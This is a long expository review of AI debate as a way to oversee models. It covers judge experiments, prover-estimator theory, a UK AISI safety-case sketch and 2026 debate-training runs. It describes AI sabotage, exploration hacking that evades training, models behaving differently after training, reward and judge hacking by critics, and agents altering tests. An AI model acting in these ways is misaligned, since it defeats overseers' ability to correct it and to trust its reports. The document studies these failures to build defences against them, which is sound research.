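The researchers measured the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right with the share of the class that the judge finds. Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that calls every answer correct. If 60% of answers are correct, such a judge is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

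The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show how often the judge's correct verdicts contained signs of its own checking, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
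| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first figure depends on the wording of the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges improved in the way required for a training reward, accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejecting correct ones about as often as before.

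Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can after seeing the solution alone, and the judge to check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's claims. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

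The condition is plausible, but the evidence is only five pairings, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Both requirements failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show whether either would be enough alone. Both logic pairings succeeded and two of the three code pairings failed, so the type of task may matter too.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics and reported gains from debate in five of eight cases. One of the new gains, for gpt-oss, came only from the critic correcting for the proposer's speeches, which had misled the judge. Debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge that saw only the proposer's solution scored 0.750. In the other four cases with gains, debate also beat the judge that saw only the solution.

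The new analysis also weakens the second half of the proposed condition. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must reflect question difficulty, since critics get the harder questions wrong. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspected that judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's verdicts, although this judge's transcripts had shown it checking 98% of the time. A model can apparently write out a verification and still adopt the critic's verdict regardless. If judges mostly do this, debate helps mainly by passing on the verdict of a critic that classifies better than the judge, and it would help little if that critic were trying to deceive.

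As in the NYU experiment, rebuttals made no difference. The judge did equally well when given only the proposer's solution and the critic's first response, so a single independent critique would produce equally good verdicts with less computation.

Julian Michael, commenting on the post, objected that macro-F1 can favour debate simply because judges say yes less often in debates. The researchers replied that accuracy had also risen, by about 11 points on logic, 7.6 on code for the larger Qwen pairing, and 2.5 and 5 in the two successful mathematics cases. Michael also doubted that this was debate at all, because a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary. The setup looked to him like "a scaffolded grader".

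The researchers accepted that their game is not adversarial, and planned to train models on both it and a zero-sum version. In their game, a proposer and critic who agreed would earn nothing, and both would lose if the answer they agreed on was wrong. But someone would still have to notice the error, and a judge would have heard no objection to the answer.

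## Theory and safety cases at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

Most experiments from 2022 to 2024 tested whether debates help a judge. Meanwhile, theorists at Google DeepMind returned to the question of what debate training would teach a model. To answer it, they needed to know which strategies win when both debaters have realistic limits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, later joined them.

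The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it counts the honest debater as winning even if finding the mistake in an obfuscated argument would take centuries and the dishonest debater wrote that argument in a minute. A guarantee about training therefore has to compare how much computation the honest and dishonest debaters need.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set two requirements for debate. An honest debater must be able to win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the number of human judgements must not grow with the length of the work. Their motivating example is a model that drafts long legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but nobody can afford to have experts read every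 draft produced in training.

The theory treats human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Well-known methods in complexity theory let a single untrusted prover convince a weak verifier, but they rely on an exact definition of the computation and fail in general when the computation consults an oracle. Methods with two competing provers still work, which gives a theoretical reason for having two debaters.

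The simplest protocol uses cross-examination:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it involves human judgement. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins otherwise.

Every step is easy to check by itself, so an honest Bob can find any mistake by going through the record. If the task takes T steps, the debaters' work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant.

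A second protocol uses probabilities because people disagree. Whenever the task needs a human judgement, Alice states how likely a person is to say yes. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer the task uses next, so neither debater controls the outcome. Bob can stop the debate at any step where Alice's probability looks wrong.

For example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves out one study because it has a clear methodological flaw. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would agree. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

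Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long task. The theorem therefore assumes that if no probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but does not depend on the length of the task. With K = 1, the paper's formula still requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one objection. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but does not estimate how many a training run would need.

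In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues expected a model to answer without a debate once it was trained. In doubly-efficient debate, the two trained models still debate each new question, but no person judges, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The main drawback of this approach is that Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that people could check. In the 2018 game, debaters could follow one path through an argument far too large to write down. Under the new rules, a programmer would have to document in advance how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any criticism a reviewer might raise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether an intermediate game could give honest debaters an efficient strategy without requiring the full argument.

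### How much the judge has to read

Cross-examination also saves the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. These bits can come from the question or the transcript, and the transcript can be any length.

Suppose a circuit of m simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads log₂ m bits for Bob's pointer and three more for the gate's output and inputs. The total is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 43 for one with a trillion.

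The main theorem extends this to essentially every problem that debate can decide under the 2018 assumptions. In the original game, the judge runs a checking program on the transcript. Here, Alice also writes out a run of that program, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, n. Debate cannot do much better, because the judge needs at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who makes random checks needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

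The method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs very few queries, though the number rises with the size of the checking program, as the trillion-gate example shows. They conclude that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum.

The comparison with human effort is looser, because most of the bits only specify where Bob is pointing, while a single human judgement might be a hard decision about whether a study is flawed. The judge's reading time may not limit debate, but an honest Bob still has to find the error. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and the paper lists computationally limited debaters and questions about human values as open problems.

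### Prover-estimator debate

The intermediate game came in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues), which returns to recursive debate. The paper illustrates obfuscation with the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims each range contains none. Both debaters know one of her claims is false, but neither can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to choose one to attack and would usually choose wrongly.

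Under the new rules Bob only has to say how likely each claim is, and Alice has to find something wrong with his numbers. Alice is the prover, who has the proposer's role, and Bob is the estimator, a kind of critic. The game runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw using Bob's probability produces a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
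3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
5. A draw from these probabilities determines which subclaims count as true, and therefore whether the claim holds (1) or not (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
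6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the game repeats from step 3 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, a person judges the claim. The verdict replaces the draw, and the reward works as in step 5.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 5 penalizes him if his probabilities for the subclaims do not fit what he said about the claim itself. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ (rho) each round, so if Bob is caught late, he loses more than he gained by lying earlier.

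For example, a game with one set of subclaims and ρ = 4 has weights of 1/16 for the first reward, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the human verdict. The question is whether most of the 12 studies of a drug show that it works, and 8 of them do.

If both players are honest, Alice earns 1/16, or 0.0625. If Bob instead says that the claim is certainly false, he has to explain away the eight studies. He loses least by saying that two of them are flawed without saying which. That leaves six out of twelve, which is not a majority, and he can give each of the eight a 75% chance of being sound. Alice picks any of them and says "too low". A person confirms that it is sound, and she earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If Bob told the truth about the studies after lying about the claim, he would lose the same amount through the consistency check. So he does better by being honest from the start.

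The table compares this with a proof that needs all 20 of its steps and with an obfuscated argument with one false claim hidden among 20.

| Situation | Bob's probability for the main claim | His probability for each supporting subclaim | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, 8 of 12 studies, Bob honest | 100% | 100% | 0.0625 |
| True claim, 8 of 12 studies, Bob lying | 0% | 75% | 0.25 |
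| True claim, 20-step proof, Bob lying | 0% | 95% | 0.05 |
| False claim, one error hidden among 20 subclaims | 0% | 95% | 0 |

In the last row, Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 5% chance of being false. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.05 in 95% of cases and loses 0.95 in the other 5%, for an average of zero. She would have gained 0.0625 by admitting that the claim was false, so obfuscation is now the worse strategy for her.

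The third row shows the drawback of this protection. Bob gives exactly the same probabilities as in the last row, but now every step is true. He loses only 0.05 by lying, less than the 0.0625 he would lose by being honest, so he lies and the game fails to confirm a valid proof.

The *stability* assumption excludes such arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in its subclaims' probabilities lead to the wrong conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. For the drug studies, errors of 0.25 can completely reverse the conclusion, so ρ = 4. For the 20-step proof, errors of 0.05 are enough, so ρ = 20. Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence tend to be stable, unlike chains in which every link must hold.

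With d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim that comes up. If she answers only a fraction c of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average reward to about c/ρ^(d+1). Bob can do this without knowing where her errors are, as long as he has probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. The proof shows that he can produce them with a limited amount of extra computation. This limit on Alice's reward holds even when her argument is unstable, so instability makes the game less useful but does not let a dishonest Alice win.

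The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

### What the proof leaves open

Bob's "limited" computation can still be large, because the bound on it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For the twelve drug studies, that factor alone is about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small fixed number.

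The bigger gap is that the proof shows a good and reasonably small Bob exists, but not that training would find him. It builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction requires the right answers, which nobody has. Training may also need around ρ^d debates to get its first useful signal, which is about a thousand with ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels. If Bob picked one of twelve subclaims at random each time, as in the older form of recursive debate, it would take about 250,000.

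A commenter on the forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two must also have similar knowledge and ability, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee fails.

Barnes praised the technical work but said it did not solve the problem she had described, which was to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones rather than just stay safe by rejecting both. She thought the new protocol did not handle her original examples and that its stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI thought many people would still learn from the result, because they had not realized that obfuscation threatens only a protocol's usefulness.

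Barnes is right about the examples, as the third and fourth rows of the table illustrate. But the result goes beyond a rule to ignore suspicious arguments, because it gives a training reward under which debaters gain nothing from obfuscation and describes precisely which honest arguments survive. Its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved for the original version that enough independent evidence produces stability, but whether such evidence is usually available, and whether a judge could tell that it is independent, are empirical questions. The 2026 version suggests using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

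### UK AISI's agenda

In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team made debate its first subject. Pfau explained in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the team did so because existing methods are inadequate for scalable oversight, even if no model is deceptive.

The team planned to write sketches of *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. A sketch may rely on methods that do not exist yet. It is meant to show exactly what is missing, so that complexity theorists, cognitive scientists and others can work on separate parts of the problem at the same time.

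The agenda's first goal is honesty. Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. The team wants to establish honesty through *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a system will meet a specification if training has enough resources, such as time, model capacity and good human data. The team thinks tests on current models give too little evidence about much more capable ones, and that full formal verification is probably too hard.

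Such a guarantee typically allows a small error rate. Learning theory usually treats the errors as random, but a capable model might choose where to make them. The agenda therefore combines the guarantees with evidence about a model's behaviour and internal workings, and with limits on where people use the model.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) gave the first full sketch of a debate-based safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They consider a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside an AI company, and focus mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results. One copy of the system discusses research with the staff but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do one or two weeks' worth of human work, and send back something like a research paper.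 The company then resets the data centre. The system would be trained with a game such as prover-estimator debate, on questions that do not involve value judgements.

The argument that the research agent is safe rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Further training brings little improvement, and the agent has not held back | Nobody yet knows how to establish that an agent has not held back |
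| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the game, and tests of human judges | Stability, and mistakes that many judges share |
| The error rate stays low when the company uses the agent | Debate training continues on the agent's real work | This does not protect against a single disastrous error |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, resets and analysis of possible attacks | The agent might coordinate its errors |

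The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call *exploration guarantees*. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. A model could prevent training from changing it by deliberately avoiding certain strategies, for example by withholding good objections. This *exploration hacking* could make training look finished when it was not. One possible test is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was not exploration hacking. Another is to use best-of-N with a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. Buhl and colleagues expect that a solution will also need new methods for examining a model's internals, which they call a major gap.

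For the second claim, they compare debate to a process, too large to run in practice, that would explore every argument and counterargument and settle each branch with a human judgement or a model's prediction of one. If debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and the process is usually right, then debate is usually right. The proof about obfuscation supports the first condition. The second depends on human judgement and on whether step-by-step arguments can capture the truth at all. For example, a good researcher's sense of which experiment to run may not reduce to such an argument.

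Prover-estimator debate also does not check whether Alice uses a word in the same sense in different subclaims, so she could make an invalid argument look valid. OpenAI's earlier cross-examination rule dealt with this kind of ambiguity, and Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine that rule with prover-estimator debate.

The third claim relies on *online training*, in which the company keeps training the agent while using it. The company uses debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and updates the model at regular intervals. This is meant to stop the agent from behaving well in training and differently afterwards. The final paper gets a stricter check, in which a separately trained version of the model debates the paper's accuracy several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

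The fourth claim depends partly on how many bad actions the agent takes. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, the run will contain about ten bad actions, so the company would need to show that successful sabotage takes many more than ten. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent times its errors to do the most damage. The argument still fails if one error is enough for sabotage, or if the agent can spread a plan over several runs despite the resets. They hope to extend the argument to such high-stakes settings, but for now it covers only cases where a few mistakes are tolerable.

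They are frank that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they leave the evidence for stability blank. Mathematics can show what happens if the assumptions hold, but several of the assumptions need experiments:

- whether debate improves performance on realistic tasks, and whether training gets close to the best strategies;
- whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice;
- whether small changes in the judgements about subclaims often reverse the conclusion;
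- how accurate human judges are, and which mistakes they share;
- whether people can settle most questions in AI research by step-by-step argument.

Earlier experiments provide little evidence on these points, because most used QuALITY and shallow debates. Researchers can check human judges' verdicts against known answers in a field such as mathematics, but judges who are accurate there may not be accurate in fields without known answers. UK AISI later took up this problem in a cognitive science programme.

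### When many judges make the same mistake

Errors that human judges share do not average out over a long training run, as random errors tend to. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, imagined judges who find cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. One debater, Alice, could word her subclaims so that her opponent, Bob, must either disagree with the judges or contradict himself, and he would lose either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue.

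Irving proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for UK AISI. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose up to that fraction of the questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on any such set of answers. With debaters of unlimited ability, she wins exactly when some argument for her claim can survive an ε-fraction of errors.

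Bob must not be able to change the set during the debate to suit himself. To prevent this, Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate would consult a person, Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule the answer. The system resets Cliff after each question so that he cannot adapt. Sampling other questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many. The weakness is that Cliff has to work out a good strategy before the debate begins.

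The fraction of questions people get wrong also depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer every debate towards the strange questions in the remaining 1%. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they still have to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with. According to the reply, larger teams with more expertise and time could in some cases produce better answers, which researchers could use to estimate the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little.

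The first suggestion is sensible but limited, because experts given more time may share the original judges' blind spots. The second leaves the question unanswered, because it gives only the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, and people may err more often than that.

The discussion also included the worry that Bob could defeat almost any argument by overruling only a small fraction of answers. Suppose an oracle could say whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob could overrule every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny share of all possible ones. Many honest claims may be just as easy to block if few human judgements bear on them.

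Requiring arguments to hold even when some answers are wrong also weakens the theoretical case for two debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) criticize debate for assuming that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They prove that a single prover is enough if the result of a computation stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, because the verifier can then spot-check the answers. In the simplest case, the number of checks is inversely proportional to the fraction of wrong answers tolerated, so tolerating 1% takes on the order of a hundred checks.

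Their robustness condition differs from Irving's because it concerns the answers used in one computation, not all the questions people might face. Their protocols also require a formal description of the computation, which a debate in ordinary language would not provide. Even so, anyone who claims that debate is the only way to verify work that relies on human judgement now needs to narrow that claim.

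### A first attempt at training

The prover-estimator paper also recommends that experiments give the debaters different roles, have the estimator state explicit probabilities, and train the estimator for several updates for each one the prover gets. The last recommendation follows from the type of equilibrium in the proof, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it.

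Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in this way and presented the results at an AAAI symposium. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions from QuALITY. The prover broke the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator gave a probability for each. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned from their verdicts in every iteration, while the prover was updated with reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

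Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In the main run, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models also failed to improve steadily. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the story.

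Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way reinforcement learning changes a model, not merely to the models' size. Their evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. By their own measure, the trained prover barely differed from the original model, so its behavior cannot show where the incentives lead. The models may have been too weak to produce sensible subclaims, the reward may have been too noisy, or the training may have been too short. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

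The experiment also departed from the theory by training the estimator to match the judge's labels rather than to win a zero-sum game. That should have made its task easier, so its poor accuracy suggests that the models lacked the basic skills for the game. The debates were shallow and included no deliberate test of obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to address. The paper describes two comparison methods, direct answers and ordinary debate, but reports no results for either, so it cannot show that another method would have done better under the same conditions.

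Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits and say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. The experiment does show that a proof about equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will make progress towards it. They sensibly propose making sure the judge's labels are reliable, then training the estimator on a fixed set of good subclaims, and only then training the two players together. They would test for obfuscation last, once the models can play the game.

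## Reinforcement learning on debates in 2026

Guan and Hou could not get small language models to learn prover-estimator debate, which is demanding for both players. Other researchers working on debate training in 2026 chose a simpler game, in which one model proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. The proposer chooses its own answer, unlike the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, so training can change how often that answer is right.

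### Why researchers returned to training

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. But most work has parts that no program can check. Tests can show that code runs, but not that another programmer could maintain it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind call tasks with such parts "fuzzy". They expect developers to rely increasingly on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgement supplies the reward. People cannot judge fast enough when a single attempt by an AI agent may run to millions of tokens. The team therefore expects each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

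The danger of rewarding a model for a judge's approval is reward hacking. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using a model's verdict on each answer as the reward and suppressing step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of other judges, drawn from three model families, accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Suppressing the reasoning made this an extreme case, because it left 80% of the answers wrong and so gave the judge more chances to accept a wrong one.

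Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it, and they propose using debate to do so. Besides wrong answers, they worry that a coding agent rewarded for altering the tests it was supposed to pass might learn that the ends justify the means and behave accordingly elsewhere. Safety researchers disagree about how strong this effect is, and some think a flawed reward is more likely to just make the model less useful.

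Another motive for debate training is that AI systems may do alignment research. At Anthropic, AI agents have already developed training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, and their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Future agents could shape the models that come after them, so it matters whether they report their results honestly. UK AISI's safety case relies on debate training to make them do so. Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models' persuasiveness will grow faster than their accuracy.

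### Why the proposer's accuracy counts

After training, Google DeepMind would use only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer learns to give correct and aligned answers. Accurate verdicts are useful only for teaching the proposer to do this, and training can sometimes succeed without them.

This is possible because reinforcement learning typically compares several attempts at the same question. A correct attempt only has to earn more on average than a wrong one. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are correct, and compare two judges:

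| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Judge accuracy | Average extra reward for being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 42% | 0.2 |

The harsh judge is right less than half the time, but it still rewards the model for being correct. The model learns nothing from the trusting judge, even though that judge is right almost twice as often as the harsh one.

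Proposer accuracy counts a correct final answer as a success even if the reasoning was bad, and it is weak evidence of honesty. Researchers can measure it only where they know the answers, so the 2026 studies used mathematics, code and puzzles to test a method meant for other kinds of work.

### Propose, critique, decide

Wells and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, trained debaters on a game they call Propose-Critique-Decide. In the short version, the judge rules after one proposal and one critique. The long version has two more turns:

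1. The proposer reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The critic reasons privately and then writes a critique.
3. The proposer replies.
4. The critic makes a final statement.
5. The judge evaluates the solution.

The group chose unequal roles because when two copies of a model each proposed an answer, they often wrote much the same solution. They then agreed with each other or argued about details that didn't matter.

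Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The group compared the two versions of the game with consultancy, where the judge sees only the proposal, and with RLVR. They expected consultancy to do worst, because a weak judge gives an unreliable reward that the proposer might also learn to manipulate, and RLVR to do best, because it rewards correct answers directly.

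Proposer accuracy on new questions rose in all four runs, and both debate runs fell between the floor and the ceiling, as the group had predicted. When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, the four runs were no longer clearly separated. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, which left little for a critic to add.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge's verdicts got worse after the first 50 steps of training on the long game, as it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language, whatever its quality. In the long game, it also learned to agree at first that the proposal looked correct, then denounce it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics misled the stronger judge, but more slowly and less completely.

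This is judge hacking by the critic, but the proposer improved anyway. The Llama judge had apparently become like the harsh judge in the table, rejecting most solutions but still rejecting wrong ones more often than correct ones.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, in which the critic gains only by getting the proposal rejected, has no incentive to be honest, and always speaks last. They suggest heavily penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or just expose subtler problems.

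The results are preliminary. They come from a single random seed, and the group spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. The group also did no run with an untrained critic, so the experiment cannot show whether training the critic helped the proposer improve.

### Imitating self-play with best-of-N

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment looked at the critic's contribution without training any models. They used a nested form of best-of-N to strengthen the proposer and the critic separately:

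1. Sample 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. Have the judge read every pair and record the probability it gives to the solution being correct.
3. For each solution, calculate the average score if the critic draws *m* critiques and uses the most damaging one.
4. Calculate how often each solution would win if the proposer draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest score from step 3.
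5. Report how likely the winning solution is to be correct.

The calculation in step 4 needs no further sampling. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, best-of-*n* selects it with probability (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10.

A made-up example shows why a stronger critic might help. These are the judge's scores for two solutions after three different critiques:

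| Solution | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | After the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong | 90% | 90% | 15% | 65% | 15% |

With an ordinary critic, the wrong solution receives a higher average reward than the correct one, because only one critique in three exposes the error. If the critic always exposed the error, the correct solution would receive the higher reward.

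The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (computer-checked mathematical proofs in the language Lean). The group picked questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

Without a critic, stronger selection of proposals raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy even as the judge accepted more solutions, the usual sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and reduced the hacking on both the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer improved results further on the programming problems and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. Debate also did better than spending an equivalent number of tokens on extra thinking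 by the proposer for the programming problems and puzzles, but not for the proofs, where extra thinking did better.

Strengthening the critic barely changed average accuracy. In a follow-up, the group separated two benefits of sampling many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over ordinary critiques helped a lot because it made each solution's score less noisy. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems when the debate included a rebuttal. If this holds in training, much of debate's value comes from having a critic comment on the answer, and competition between two improving players matters less than the 2018 proposal assumed.

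The results varied between questions. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, mostly because they were better at finding inputs on which the program fails. In one example, the program must give the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula. For a star with two arms of length one, a weak critic calculated an answer of 6, which matched the formula, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic calculated an answer of 4 and reported a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

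Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a success, but the critique's calculation is wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches the end of one arm and getting to the other end takes four more steps on average. The formula is wrong, as the critique claims, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on a false calculation. A reward based on verdicts would have reinforced that calculation.

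Gould and colleagues leave open the possibility that strengthening the critic may still help. Their estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so they could have missed a small effect, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to start fooling an ordinary critic. The debaters also had no private reasoning, and critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. Finally, best-of-N selects answers to one question at a time, so it cannot show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others.

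### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, which they left unchanged. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

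The reward in debate worked as follows:

1. The proposer reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reasons privately and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides eight separate times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes of eight accept the answer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
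5. The critic loses reward for exceeding the word limit.

In the RLAIF baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the RLVR run, an answer checker replaced the judge. The researchers measured progress against the correct answers in every run but used them as a reward only in RLVR.

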